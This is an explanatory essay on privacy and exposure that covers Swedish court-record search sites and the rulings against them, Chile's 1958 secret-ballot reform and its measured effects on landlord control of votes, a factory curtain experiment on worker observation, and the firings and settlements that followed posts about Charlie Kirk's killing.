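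The same problem could arise with the tax lists. An employee who learns that her manager looked up her income can do little about it. She may decide not to look up the manager's income to see whether she is underpaid, because the manager would find out. A rule that treats both searches the same could therefore discourage the weaker party more. The national totals do not show whether that happened, because they do not separate idle searches from useful ones or record who gave up searching.

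Norway also had unusually good conditions for its rule, because a state agency held the original data and a national login identified each user. Face search has neither, so when a stranger uploads someone's photograph to PimEyes, the person in the photograph cannot look up who searched for them. A legislature could require face-search companies to keep logs that people can check, but it could not enforce the requirement against someone running the software at home. The Norwegian rule also worked on people with weak motives. It is unclear whether it would stop someone with a strong motive, such as an employer checking an applicant's past, and Sweden shows how much can depend on that.

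### How Swedish court cases became searchable

Sweden's principle of public access dates from 1766. It gives everyone the right to read public authorities' documents without stating a reason, unless a secrecy rule applies. Criminal judgments are generally public. They contain the defendant's personal details, the offence and the penalty, and often much about victims and witnesses. Until recently, courts usually released them to anyone who asked, even in large batches.

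The state also keeps a criminal register, but it restricts access and deletes old entries after a number of years, somewhat like the automatic sealing some American states have adopted. Court archives never delete judgments, but this mattered less for most of their history because a person had to know roughly what to ask for.

Lexbase changed this when it opened in January 2014. Its operator collected court judgments and let visitors search them by name or address, with a map that marked where the people in them lived. Anyone could pay to read the documents. The database covers people who have been the subject of criminal proceedings, so it can include people the court acquitted. Someone with a name from a face search could now link it to a record, the next of the four steps, in about a minute.

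The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) appears to forbid this. It allows conviction data to be processed only under official control or under a law with suitable safeguards, and only the authorities may keep comprehensive registers of convictions. But Lexbase had a publishing certificate, an *utgivningsbevis*. Swedish constitutional law protects newspapers and broadcasters from interference, and database operators can apply for a certificate that gives their databases the same protection. Under Sweden's data-protection act, the GDPR does not apply where it would conflict with those constitutional laws.

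That left people in the database with only a claim for defamation. Defamation law suits the problem poorly, because a publisher has a defence if the information is true and publishing it was justified. The privacy authority, IMY, could not help them either, because it had long held that it had no power to supervise search services with certificates. It reversed that view only in May 2024, as it explained in *Tillsynsskrivelse Fuplex AB*, a letter to the company behind Krimfup, a rival of Lexbase.

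When parliament created the certificates, its constitution committee worried that they might protect databases that were simply registers of people. Governments later put forward two bills, in the 2017/18 and 2021/22 sessions, to reconcile press freedom with protection for data about offences, but those provisions did not become law. Swedish law did come to let the GDPR govern the publication of other sensitive data, such as health data, even by certificate holders. As a result, a person in one of these databases had better protection for a diagnosis than for a twenty-year-old theft conviction.

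### What the courts decided in 2025 and 2026

The Swedish Supreme Court acted first, in February 2025, in a case about Siren, a news agency that collects court documents and supplies news material to newspapers and broadcasters. Siren had asked an appeal court for a large number of criminal judgments, indictments and case registers. In *The Supreme Court Decision Ä 3457-24* (2025), the majority held that EU law did not allow Sweden to release criminal judgments on a large scale into databases where almost no data protection applied, even when the recipient was a journalist.

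The court left the constitutional protection for databases in place and relied on an existing secrecy rule. Under this rule, an authority must withhold personal data if it can presume that the recipient will process the data in breach of the GDPR. The rule's predecessor dates from 1973, when legislators already worried that people would build new registers out of official ones. The majority decided that officials should judge the recipient's processing by the GDPR's standards, whether or not the GDPR legally binds the recipient. Siren's database has constitutional protection because Siren is a news agency, but that protection therefore made no difference when Siren requested the documents.

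Siren still got the documents, with conditions. It may use names in its own news stories, but it may not give customers or the public the documents or a search function in a way that reveals names, identity numbers or addresses. On the same day, the court imposed conditions on a company that sells background checks and does some journalism.

This restores a good deal of practical obscurity. Officials need to ask what a recipient will do with the data only when something concrete suggests a problem, such as a request for a large number of documents. Someone who wants a single judgment can usually still get it. The method is weaker against companies that already hold years of judgments, because an archive cannot attach conditions to documents it has already released.

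In 2023, a man whom the EU's Court of Justice identifies only as ND sued over his listing on Lexbase. A court had convicted him in January 2011, and Lexbase kept the judgment online until February 2024, when it removed it under its own storage policy, not in response to his requests. According to *Efter förhandsavgörandet* (Eriksson, 2026), he says that the state had already deleted his conviction from the criminal register and that he had repeatedly asked the company to do the same. He is seeking 300,000 kronor, about €26,000.

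The Swedish court handling the claim asked the EU court whether Sweden's exemption was lawful. In July 2026, in the Court of Justice of the EU's *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026), the judges answered three questions:

- A country may exempt publishers from parts of the GDPR only for journalism or for academic, artistic or literary expression, and not for publishing in general.
- A country may not leave people with defamation as their only remedy. They must be able to complain to the privacy authority, go to court under the GDPR and claim compensation.
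- Selling access to criminal judgments is not journalism unless the publisher aims to inform the public, follows the profession's ethical rules, checks the facts, and edits the material or at least applies an editorial policy.

The judges counted it against Lexbase that anyone who paid could read the documents, which apparently had not been edited. Charging money or writing about crime does not disqualify a publisher. The judges left it to the Swedish court to confirm the facts about Lexbase, and the case returned there in October 2026.

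On 3 November, without waiting for the result, IMY reprimanded Lexbase and Krimfup for unlawfully processing data about crimes, and two general people-search sites, MrKoll and Upplysning, for failing to delete private individuals' data on request (Karpmyr, 2026, *IMY*). IMY had received about 3,800 complaints about the four companies. A reprimand carries no fine, so the companies have lost their legal protection but have not yet had to pay anything for relying on it.

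The legislature has moved more slowly. *Personuppgifter och mediegrundlagarna* (SOU, 2024), a government inquiry's report, proposed changes to both constitutional laws on the media in October 2024. In the 2025/26 session, parliament's constitution committee recommended rejecting all the motions from individual members on media law, including some about personal data and search services (Konstitutionsutskottet, *Tryck- och yttrandefrihet, massmediefrågor*). The committee may not oppose reform, since Swedish committees often reject members' motions while the government is working on a subject. Amending these laws also takes two votes with an election in between.

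### The case for openness

Defenders of Swedish openness argue that courts punish people in the public's name, and that the public can check them only if it can read their decisions. A reporter or criminologist investigating whether judges sentence immigrants more harshly needs thousands of judgments. The law firm Schjødt, in *Court files and the shift towards privacy* (2025), argued that the Supreme Court's decisions would discourage investigative journalism and academic research and weaken procedural justice.

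Three of the seven justices dissented in Siren's case, and two of them, Henrik Jermsten and Thomas Bull, would have released everything without conditions. The two argued that the GDPR lets each country balance privacy and free expression in its own way, that neither right ranks above the other, and that countries such as Austria and the Netherlands also exempt journalism broadly. They added that the earlier EU judgments on which the majority relied did not concern freedom of expression.

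Later cases give some support to these worries. In June 2026 the Supreme Court gave Qura, a legal database, about two years of an appeal court's decisions, but released the criminal ones only on condition that Qura neither pass them on nor make them searchable for others. The court accepted that Qura's work is partly journalistic, according to its summary, *Sekretess vid en omfattande begäran avseende olika typer av domar och beslut* (Högsta domstolen, 2026). The condition prevents lawyers from searching those criminal decisions for precedents through Qura, though they rarely need the defendant's name. In October an administrative appeal court refused to give a news agency documents from the prosecution authority and cited the Lexbase judgment among its reasons, according to *Nyhetsbyrå nekas få ut handlingar* (Kindbom, 2026).

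The strongest objection to the new approach is that officials and judges now have to decide who counts as a journalist before they release documents in bulk, and a state that disliked a publication could abuse that power. Still, most of what the defenders want does not require letting strangers search for people by name. Researchers could study sentencing with names removed, and Siren's reporters can still name a defendant in a story. But a parent who wants to check a babysitter loses something that Lexbase provided, and no version of the Swedish compromise restores it without exposing everyone else on the list.

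### What is known about the people listed

The evidence of harm to convicted people is thin. The 3,800 complaints show that many people objected to being in these databases, but they also cover two sites that are not mainly about crime, and a complaint does not show that anyone lost a job or a flat. ND's case shows that a listing could outlast the state's own record. The wider effect would also be hard to measure, because Lexbase opened for the whole country at once, whereas Norway's paper catalogues let economists compare places where little had changed with places where much had. Swedish credit records disappear after a fixed time, so they offer a better test of what happens when a bad mark is removed.

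A search log like Norway's would probably do little for people with convictions. It might put off a curious neighbour, but an employer has a practical reason to look, and an applicant who learned of the search could hardly punish the employer for it. Restricting the supply of records is more likely to help. Until 16 March 2026, Svensk Bakgrundsanalys ran background checks for clients entirely under its publishing certificate, according to IMY's *Svensk Bakgrundsanalys AB beslut efter tillsyn* (2026). Other firms that did the same now face the GDPR's limits on data about crimes. Lawyers at Setterwalls (2025) had already warned employers that the Supreme Court's decisions might make such checks harder.

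Employers can also ask applicants for an extract from the state's criminal register, and applicants who want the job can hardly refuse. According to Conventus Law, Sweden's Labour Court ruled in March 2026 that an employer who only received and read such an extract had not processed personal data under the GDPR. But the extract leaves out convictions that the state has deleted, so a man in ND's position could hand it over without revealing what he did in 2011 or earlier.

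## The secret ballot in Chile, and other places kept from view

A privacy right that people can waive, such as a Swedish job applicant's right to keep a register extract private, gives them little protection against anyone they cannot safely refuse. The secret ballot avoids this problem. A voter can tell his landlord how he voted but cannot prove it, so the landlord gains little by asking.

Reformers wanted the secret ballot for places where powerful people already knew everyone. A nineteenth-century landowner knew his tenants' names, families and debts, and could evict them. The secret ballot hid only how they voted, and he still knew the rest and could still evict them.

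### How landlords checked votes

British voters declared their choice openly until 1872. Lord Stanley said in 1841 that people forecast a county election by counting the great landowners and the tenants under each. In Prussian Silesia, a landlord announced before the 1863 election that he would dismiss workers who voted against the king's ministers and close his accounts with merchants who sold to them.

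People could still check how others voted after open voting ended, because political parties often printed the ballot papers. German voters had to get a paper from a candidate or his agents, so a farm worker might never be able to get one for the other side. In France, papers differed slightly in thickness, colour or size, so election officials could work out how someone had voted and tell the voter's employer. France did not have an effective secret ballot until 1913.

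Chile abolished open voting in 1925 but let each party keep its own ballot paper, which a voter had to ask for. Landowners often handed their workers the paper they wanted cast and drove them to the polling station. They had usually also got these workers registered by teaching them to sign their names, since only literate people could vote.

The remedy was a single state-printed ballot that lists all the candidates and that each voter marks in private. Australia first used it in 1856, so it became known as the Australian ballot. Chile adopted it on 31 May 1958 under President Carlos Ibáñez, a former dictator who had returned to office leading a mixed, mostly left-wing coalition. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2008) say they think he was gambling that it would upset the existing party system.

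### Why secrecy has to be compulsory

Most privacy rights let a person decide what to disclose, but ballot secrecy binds even voters who would gladly show their paper. If willing voters could leave with proof, a landlord could ask all his tenants for it and assume that anyone who refused had voted against his wishes. Compulsory secrecy also works against bribery, because a voter can take a party's money and vote for its opponent. Many countries therefore reject a ballot paper if the voter has signed it or made a mark that could identify them.

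Voting at home weakens the secrecy of the ballot, because a relative or an employer can watch the voter fill it in. Estonia, which lets people vote online, allows them to vote again and counts only the last vote, so someone who voted under pressure can change their vote later in private.

Phones are another problem, because a voter can photograph a marked ballot. New Hampshire made it illegal to share such photos, but a federal appeals court struck down the ban in 2016 as a restriction on speech, noting that the state had found no vote-buying complaints involving them. Camera glasses would make it harder for polling staff to notice a voter taking a photo.

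Face search hardly affects a well-run polling station. The staff already know who has come to vote, and usually tick off each name. The secret ballot blocks the second of the four steps from identifying people to acting against them, because there is no record of the choice to link to the name. Someone could still guess a person's vote from their posts or friends, but a guess is too unreliable to be a good basis for a bribe.

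### What happened in Chile

The Chilean reform is a good test of how much the secret ballot matters, because some parts of the country had many more dependent workers than others. Large estates employed *inquilinos*, tenant labourers who lived on the estate with their families under long-term arrangements that often passed from father to son. They were better off than migrant farm workers and had a lot to lose if they were forced to leave.

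Baland and Robinson explain how this gave landlords control over votes. Suppose a labourer could earn 100 pesos elsewhere, and his landlord pays him the equivalent of 120 because that is the cheapest way to make him work hard without constant supervision. A party would pay 5 pesos for his vote, and he values voting as he pleases at 10. Leaving the estate would get him at most 115, so he stays and votes as the landlord wishes. The landlord controls the vote whenever the premium he pays over outside wages is at least as large as the price of the vote plus the value of voting freely. He already pays this premium to get hard work, so control costs him nothing extra, which is why parties found it cheaper to get votes from landlords than from individuals. The threat of dismissal stops working once the landlord can no longer tell who disobeyed.

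If this is right, districts with many tenant labourers should have voted more heavily for the right-wing parties, which the landowners supported, and the difference should have disappeared after 1958. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 of Chile's 295 municipalities, using farm censuses from 1955 and 1965 to count the labourers.

In 1957, the right's vote share was about 6 points higher in municipalities where the ratio of tenant labourers to voters was one standard deviation (14 percentage points) higher. By 1965, this ratio no longer predicted how a municipality voted. Between the two elections, the right's share fell by 16 points in municipalities with fewer tenant labourers than the median and by 30 points in those with more. In Colchagua, a province dominated by large estates, it fell from 70% to 22.5%.

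The right was losing votes all over Chile in these years, mostly to the Christian Democrats. Its share fell from 50% to 17% in the four provinces of the northern Central Valley, where estates with tenant labourers were most common, and from 31% to 12% in a group of provinces with far fewer such estates. It lost nearly two-thirds of its share in both groups, which meant a larger drop in percentage points where it had been stronger, so a general collapse could explain much of the narrowing between regions.

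The best evidence against this explanation comes from an earlier collapse in 1953, when Ibáñez's supporters swept the congressional elections and the traditional parties fell from over 60% of the vote to about a third. The link between tenant labour and right-wing votes was as strong that year as in 1949 and 1957, so a bad election for the right had not been enough to break it. The link weakened in 1961, at the first parliamentary election under the new ballot, and was gone by 1965.

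Baland and Robinson also considered whether the growth of the electorate could explain the result, since most newly registered voters may not have been tenant labourers. They repeated the analysis under several assumptions about who had registered, and again using the number of tenant labourers in 1935, long before the reform. The pattern held, though it was weaker under the least plausible assumptions. Other changes are harder to rule out as explanations. In 1958 Chile also banned electoral pacts between parties in some elections and ended its ban on the Communist Party. These changes applied everywhere, but they may have mattered more on the estates. No one can check how individual labourers voted, because the new ballot hid their choices from researchers as well as landlords.

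The right did not lose power at once. Its candidate, Jorge Alessandri, won the presidency in 1958, a few months after the reform, by about 33,000 votes out of 1.2 million.

### What a controlled vote was worth

If buyers paid for the votes that came with an estate, its price should have dropped when the ballot became secret. Baland and Robinson (2012), in *The Political Value of Land*, tested this with advertisements in the newspaper *El Mercurio* for 1,117 farms of more than 50 hectares, published between August 1956 and December 1960. The average asking price per hectare, adjusted for inflation, fell by 36% after the reform. They attribute a price fall of about a quarter to landowners' loss of control over their tenant labourers' votes.

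This estimate is less reliable than the one for voting. The prices are asking prices, and high inflation made them difficult to adjust. In an earlier version of the study, Baland and Robinson found that average prices fell from 266 to 160 (40%) in the two regions with the most tenant labourers, and from 87 to 56 (36%) in the rest of the country. The two falls are similar, and the larger effect appears only after the statistical model adjusts for farm size, province and changes over time.

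Landowners might also have sold because they feared that freer voting would bring a government that would take their land. Baland and Robinson reply that Alessandri was a conservative, that the stock market rose slightly after his election, and that Chile did not pass a law allowing it to expropriate farms because of their size until 1967. They concede that they cannot entirely disprove another explanation, that people had bought land as protection against inflation and sold it when inflation slowed.

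They also tried to estimate independently what the votes should have been worth. Parties bought votes openly in the cities early in the century, paying perhaps 40 to 100 pesos each in 1915. Adjusted for inflation and the larger electorate, these prices imply that the tenant labourers' own votes made up 4% to 13% of a large farm's value. Counting their families' votes roughly doubles these figures. A quarter of the land's value is therefore possible but near the top of the range, though landlords probably got more from politicians than the price of a vote, which would raise the range.

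### Believing that the ballot is secret

Voters who think that their landlord can find out how they voted will behave as if he could, whatever the law requires. This may partly explain why the change in Chile was smaller in 1961 than in 1965, though parties also needed time to start campaigning on the estates.

Doubt about ballot secrecy is common even in countries with a long history of secret voting. In an American survey reported in *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (2012), 25% of respondents did not believe their votes were kept secret, and over 70% told other people how they had voted. Social pressure appeared to have more influence on the votes of people who doubted ballot secrecy. The survey cannot show that doubt caused this difference, because people who doubt official promises may differ from others in many ways.

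In a passage that the economist Blattman quotes on his blog, the political scientists Gerber, Huber, Doherty and Dowling point out that people dislike lying and keeping secrets. Someone who expects friends or relatives to ask about the election may find it easiest to vote the way those people want. The secret ballot prevents them from checking the answer, but they can still ask, and an honest person may feel bound to tell the truth.

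In *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy*, Dowling, Doherty and colleagues (2019) found that many Americans thought someone could match their ballot to their name, or could have seen their choice as they marked it. Both worries are partly about the polling station, where an election office could address them by, for example, moving the booths further apart.

*Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?* reports a field experiment in which reassuring people about ballot secrecy raised turnout. Before the 2010 general election, Gerber, Huber and colleagues sent registered voters letters that explained how the law protects the secrecy of the ballot. Turnout rose among people with no record of having voted before, but apparently not among those who had voted. This fits the team's surveys, in which people who had never voted were especially likely to doubt that the ballot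 was secret. So some people had been staying away because they doubted a protection they already had, and a letter brought a few of them to the polls.

### What the secret ballot costs

In the United States, most states adopted the secret ballot around 1890, and turnout fell in the following decades. The economist Jac Heckelman estimated in 1995 that secrecy had lowered turnout in elections for state governor by about seven percentage points. He argues that parties stopped paying people to vote when they could no longer check how those people voted. If so, many of the lost votes had been bought, and losing them may not have harmed democracy.

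The other American loss was more serious. Voters could recognise a party's ballot paper by its colour or a picture, but the official ballot often required them to read a list of names. In the South, where slave states had forbidden teaching enslaved people to read, this kept many Black citizens from voting, and some legislators supported the official ballot for that reason. Many countries now print party symbols beside the names, which solves most of the problem while keeping the vote secret.

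The philosopher John Stuart Mill objected to the secret ballot on principle. He argued that a vote is a trust that affects everyone else, so people should cast it in public and be ready to defend it. He had a point about selfish voting, but in rural Chile a labourer who voted in public had to answer to his landlord. Mill's argument is much stronger for members of parliament, who hold power on behalf of others and whose votes are normally public in most democracies.

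The secret ballot may also have led some labourers to lose their homes. If landlords kept tenant labourers partly for their votes, they had less reason to do so after 1958. Between 1955 and 1965 the number of tenant labourers in Chile fell by about 10%, while the total number of farm workers grew by nearly a third. Baland and Robinson could not separate the effect of the ballot from the longer decline of the old estates.

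### A curtain in a phone factory

Employers today rarely have reason to watch how their workers vote, but many watch them work. The management scholar Ethan Bernstein studied how being watched affected workers at a factory in southern China that made mobile phones and other devices for well-known brands. The halls were open from end to end so that managers could see every production line and copy good ideas from one to another.

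In *The Transparency Paradox*, Bernstein (2012) had three Chinese-born students from his university work on factory lines for a month. Only three managers knew who they were. Other workers soon taught them faster ways to do their tasks, and told them to stop using these whenever a manager or customer came near. For instance, the official way to attach barcode stickers was to apply each one separately and then scan it. The workers scanned the stickers while they were still on the roll, which made applying them at least four times as fast.

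The workers were paid a flat rate for each shift, so they earned nothing extra for working faster. They hid their improvements because showing them was risky and explaining them took time. A manager who saw someone ignoring the posted instructions might blame any later fault on that. Engineers wanted measurements before they would change a process, and as one former line worker said, "We don't have the kind of data they want." The suggestion boxes stayed empty. The open halls even made hiding easier, since workers could see managers coming from far away and tell their rank by the colour of their hats.

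Bernstein returned to run an experiment that would make the lines more visible. When he had a curtain put up between two lines to keep them from influencing each other, a worker remarked that they would get much more done if the curtains went all the way around. He tested her idea instead. Two randomly chosen lines, each with a day and a night shift, worked behind curtains for five months, while the other 28 shifts carried on as before.

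The curtained shifts went from an average of 216 fault-free units an hour to 240, while the others stayed at about 218. Bernstein puts the gain at up to 10–15%, but his hour-by-hour analysis, which allows for differences between lines, gives about 14.5 units, or roughly 7%. People probably didn't work harder just because they felt special. The night shift believed the curtain was there for the day shift, yet its output rose more than the day shift's.

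Behind the curtain, workers openly swapped places when someone fell behind, and learned each other's jobs in quiet periods. They copied down the English error messages on their computers and found an engineer to translate them, so they could fix simple faults themselves. The students counted 16 new ideas being tried in the first week. Much of the gain also came from not having to post lookouts, perform for visitors or deal with passers-by who picked things up and chatted.

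Managers could still see the output and quality of each line in real time, and they could walk in whenever they liked. Analysts noticed the improvement after about a month, and other staff then came to see how the workers had done it. Similarly, in an election everybody sees the total but not how a particular person voted. In both cases the people in charge get the result they are entitled to without watching how each person contributes to it.

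A place to try things unobserved matters most to people whose mistakes others will remember. If a worker's new method failed behind the curtain, she could drop it without a reprimand. Such privacy should also help someone drafting an unpopular argument or learning a trade after prison, though Bernstein's experiment did not test that.

The study covered only two lines in one factory, and production schedules were too busy for him to take the curtains down again and see whether output fell. He also notes that the result may not apply to individuals, since other researchers found that supermarket cashiers worked faster when more productive colleagues could see them. A curtain can also hide dangerous shortcuts. Some workers at the factory cut the fingertips off their protective gloves. They considered this harmless, but the output figures would not have shown an injury that developed slowly.

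Curtains are also less useful against newer equipment. *Making transparency transparent*, Bernstein's later review of research on observation at work, describes smart cameras and wearable trackers that can follow a worker continuously. An employer who wanted to recreate the curtain today would have to promise not to record certain things, and workers would have to believe that promise, as voters have to believe their ballots are secret.

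### Dissent that needs a name

A vote can be secret because every vote counts the same, whoever casts it. Most other dissent depends on people being seen. Crowds are persuasive partly because each person in them took the trouble, and perhaps a risk, to turn up. A court usually needs to know who a witness is before it can test the evidence, and a complaint about a manager often identifies the employee who made it because it contains details that only one person could know. A petition needs signatures, and Doug Heinz's neighbours in Shasta County could read the names on his petition.

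Anonymity can help with parts of these activities. Workers can vote in secret on whether to strike, and a newspaper can protect a source. But the strike itself is public, and so is filming an immigration arrest or publishing an opinion under one's own name.

Landowners in Chile could easily identify strikers. In the 1940s, according to a former interior minister, Arturo Olavarría, police would arrive at an estate with a convoy of trucks and ask which workers wished to continue the strike. Those who did had to load their families, animals and belongings onto the trucks and leave. Olavarría said he had turned this "into a system". Baland and Robinson conclude that employers can use the threat of dismissal to control any political activity they can observe, even where the ballot is secret. After 1958, a tenant labourer could vote for the Socialists without his landlord knowing, but the landlord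 could still see if he went on strike for better pay.

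## Workers punished for posts about Charlie Kirk's killing

Most employers used to hear little of what their staff said about politics outside work. Social media changed that, because a remark posted for friends is in writing, and any of them can copy it and send it to the employer. In September 2025, after Charlie Kirk was killed, a great many Americans reported posts to employers at the same time.

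On 10 September a gunman killed Charlie Kirk, a 31-year-old conservative activist, at an event at Utah Valley University. Kirk had founded Turning Point USA, a youth movement that supports President Trump. Over the next two months, employers fired, suspended, investigated or otherwise disciplined more than 600 people for what they had said about his death. More than 350 of them worked in education. Reuters counted the cases from court records, public statements, local news reports and interviews, and The Inquirer published the investigation as *The Charlie Kirk purge*. The true number is probably higher, since many employers keep dismissals quiet and none of the 21 federal agencies Reuters asked gave a figure.

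### How the posts reached employers

Libs of TikTok, an X account run by Chaya Raichik, began singling people out about 30 minutes after Trump announced Kirk's death, starting with a Massachusetts teacher who had written that she and others were not offering sympathy. By the end of the night the account had published or reposted the professional details of 37 people, and within a week it had named at least 134. Scott Presler, another influencer, told his followers to screenshot everyone who was celebrating. When he asked for submissions on 12 September, he got more than 2,700 replies in a day. Vice President JD Vance, speaking on Kirk's own podcast, urged listeners to "call their employer".

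A typical post showed the offending remark beside the name and phone number of the writer's employer. Hundreds of angry or threatening messages usually followed, and one person described getting a call every minute for a full day.

Hardly any of this required new technology. Most of the writers had used their own names, so the campaign mainly had to link each name to a workplace. Privacy settings did little to stop it. Suzanne Swierc, a health educator at Ball State University in Indiana, had set her Facebook page to private, but someone took a screenshot, and it circulated through a public portal that Indiana's attorney general ran for complaints about education, according to Axios' *$2 million and counting paid out in Charlie Kirk settlements*. Eastern Florida State College learned of an accountant's posts from an anonymous letter, The News Service of Florida's *College Employee Fights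 Firing Over Kirk Posts* reported. A pseudonym would have protected some of these people better than a private page did, which is one reason software that can unmask pseudonyms matters for dissent.

In at least five cases, the crowd blamed people for comments that others had written. A website that was compiling a blacklist disappeared after collecting tens of thousands of dollars in cryptocurrency.

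### What each side said it was doing

Some of the posts were vicious. A Virginia teacher hoped that Kirk had "suffered through all of it", and another person wrote, "One down, plenty to go." Republican officials argued that people who glorify violence should not hold positions of trust, and supporters of the firings said that free speech does not mean freedom from its consequences. They wanted higher standards for doctors, teachers, lawyers and emergency workers because strangers have to rely on them. Turning Point USA said that gloating over the death was disqualifying but that respectful disagreement was every American's right.

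Employers gave more practical reasons for punishing workers. Schools cited disruption to teaching. Delta Air Lines said some employees' comments clashed with its values and broke its social media policy, and United said it would not tolerate attempts to justify political violence.

But many of the people punished had not celebrated the killing. Lauren Vaughn, a kindergarten assistant in South Carolina, quoted Kirk's 2023 statement that some gun deaths were "worth it" to preserve the right to bear arms, and added "Thoughts and prayers." She says the prayer was sincere and that she hoped her friends would rethink their views on guns. Her school district read the post as an apparent endorsement of the murder and fired her. A friend who knew that Vaughn drilled five-year-olds in hiding from gunmen might have understood the post as she says she meant it, but the strangers who saw a screenshot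 didn't know this about her.

At least a dozen people who had condemned the shooting still lost their jobs or were suspended. One was Joshua Bregy, a climate scientist at Clemson, a public university in South Carolina. He had shared a post that said no one should be gunned down but that Kirk should not become a martyr. On 12 September Clemson promised to stand by free speech. The next day Trump reposted a state lawmaker's call to defund the university. Clemson fired Bregy on 16 September, after a letter from the leaders of both houses of the state legislature.

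American employers had punished political speech from both the left and the right before Kirk's killing. Advocacy groups cited by Reuters counted 22 academics dismissed in 2020, mostly for comments deemed insensitive after the murder of George Floyd, and more than 160 people fired in 2024 in connection with pro-Palestinian advocacy. In 2019 a school district in Fort Worth, Texas, fired an English teacher who had asked Trump on Twitter to remove illegal immigrants from its schools. The state's education commissioner, Mike Morath, ruled that the First Amendment protected her, but the courts later upheld the firing, according to Baptist News Global. In 2025 Morath urged districts to report teachers for their posts about Kirk.

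### How courts treat public employees' speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution restrains the government, including a government body that acts as an employer. A state university, a school district and a sheriff's office therefore cannot punish speech as freely as an airline can. They also have services to run, and the Supreme Court has tried to allow for both since *Pickering v. Board of Education* in 1968, a case about a teacher who lost his job after criticising his school board in a letter to a newspaper. Courts now work through four questions:

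1. Did the employee speak on a matter of public concern? A grievance about one's own shifts usually fails here. The killing of a political figure passes, however offensive the remark.
2. Did the employee speak as a citizen? Since *Garcetti v. Ceballos* in 2006, the First Amendment has not protected what public employees write as part of their official duties. A post from home on a personal account normally counts as a citizen's speech.
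3. Does the value of the speech outweigh the employer's interest in running its service? The employer can rely on a reasonable prediction of disruption and need not wait for it to happen. Judges usually give a police force more room than, for example, a college accounts office.
4. Did the speech cause the punishment? An employer can still win by proving that it would have done the same thing anyway.

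A 1987 precedent closely resembles the Kirk cases. Ardith McPherson did clerical work for a constable in Texas. When she heard in 1981 that someone had shot President Reagan, she told a co-worker that if they went for him again, she hoped they would get him. Another employee overheard, and the constable fired her. In *Rankin v. McPherson*, the Supreme Court ruled for her five to four, reasoning that she had been talking about the president's policies, that the remark had not interfered with the office's work, and that her job involved no policymaking, confidential matters or contact with the public.

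A worker who wins on all four questions may still get no money. Federal courts generally cannot order a state agency to pay damages for such a violation, so the worker sues the responsible officials personally. They can claim qualified immunity, which protects them unless earlier cases had made it clear that their conduct was unlawful. Under a balancing test, an official can usually argue that no earlier case had quite the same facts.

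In one of the Kirk cases, Erika Santos, the accountant at Eastern Florida State College, sued the supervisor who had fired her. In August 2026 a federal court refused the supervisor immunity at that stage, according to the ACLU of Florida (2026), which represented Santos. The court held that long-standing precedent had given officials fair warning that firing someone for speaking as a citizen on public affairs, with no evidence of actual or reasonably expected disruption, could violate the First Amendment. The college's side settled for $250,000 in October.

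### Who caused the disruption

Most of these disputes depended on the third question. Lawyers call it a heckler's veto when a speaker's opponents create trouble so that the authorities will silence the speaker. A campaign of phone calls can work this way when the callers disrupt a school and the school then cites the disruption as its reason for firing a teacher.

In the cases that reached a settlement, the evidence of disruption was often weak. Brittney Brown studied birds for the Florida Fish and Wildlife Conservation Commission. She reposted a joke from an account that pretends to be a whale. The joke was that whales cared about Kirk's death as much as he had cared about murdered schoolchildren. The commission fired her a day after Libs of TikTok highlighted her. An official told the court that the agency had received hundreds of complaints, but the evidence it had to hand over included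 only about 50, according to FOX 29's *Florida biologist awarded $485K settlement after firing*. The court sanctioned the agency, NPR reported in a June 2026 story on the website of the Boston public broadcaster GBH (2026).

The employer's case against Maria Ruhtenberg, a public defender in Iowa for 15 years, was even weaker. Her posts, which only her Facebook friends could see, included the words "you reap what you sow" but also said that the killer should go to prison. One of those friends, whom she barely knew, complained to her employer, and a right-wing website asked for comment. The state fired her less than five days after her first post. Her chief testified that people perceived the posts as condoning violence, but nobody else had raised any concern.

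Brown and Ruhtenberg benefited from how few people complained. A campaign that jammed a school's phone lines for a week would give the school a better defence, even if every caller lived in another state and had no connection to it. The lawyers warned that a heckler's veto depends on the facts, so a teacher targeted by someone famous may have little protection. Courts could address this by counting only disruption from people who deal with the employer, such as pupils, parents, patients and colleagues. They have not clearly done so, and it would be hard to tell a local parent from a stranger who claims to be one.

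### What the cases have paid

By November 2025, Reuters had found at least 19 lawsuits against employers who had punished Kirk's critics. Settlements followed through 2026, and public employers paid most of the sums that are known:

- The University of Tennessee agreed in June to pay $1.9 million to Tamar Shirinian, an assistant professor who had written that the world was "better off without him" and had insulted Kirk's widow, according to Jarrett (2026), in *Schools, Counties Losing Thousands After Firings Over Kirk Comments*.
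- Austin Peay State University, also in Tennessee, paid $500,000 to Darren Michael, a theatre professor who had shared an old headline about Kirk and guns, and gave him back his tenured post.
- Florida paid Brown $485,000. This included $235,000 in damages, $40,000 in back pay and $210,000 for her lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Florida Scientist Fired Over Kirk Post Wins $485,000 From State* (2026). The commission later settled with two more workers, which brought its total to $615,000, according to the Tallahassee Democrat, as quoted in The Stochastic Parrot's *Florida Paid $615,000 to Settle the Kirk Firings* (2026).
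- A Georgia school district paid Michelle Mickens, a former finalist for the state's teacher of the year, nearly $300,000, as reported by Alexander (2026), in *Ga. teacher gets nearly $300K in settlement*.
- Ball State paid Swierc $225,000. In Iowa, the state paid Ruhtenberg $125,000 and a school district paid the English teacher Melisa Crook $145,000.

Ten public employees have received about $4 million in total, including the $250,000 for Santos. Larry Bushart, a retired police officer, received another $835,000 after spending 37 days in a Tennessee jail for posting a meme that quoted Trump on a school shooting. Axios had counted about $2 million in May, including Bushart's money, so the total more than doubled in five months. In the most recent settlement, in late November, Gaston County Schools in North Carolina settled with Holly Ackerman, a teacher who had sued in July. Cedar News'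 *Gaston schools, former teacher settle suit tied to Charlie Kirk remark* (2026) does not report the terms.

Shirinian wrote one of the harshest posts and received the largest sum. That fits the law, under which a remark on public affairs does not lose its protection because it is offensive. But employers also settle to avoid the time and expense of litigation, which the chairman of the university's board said would be better spent on the institution's mission. None of these payments came from a jury's verdict. They show that public employers expected to lose, or to spend more by fighting, and they do not bind any court in later cases.

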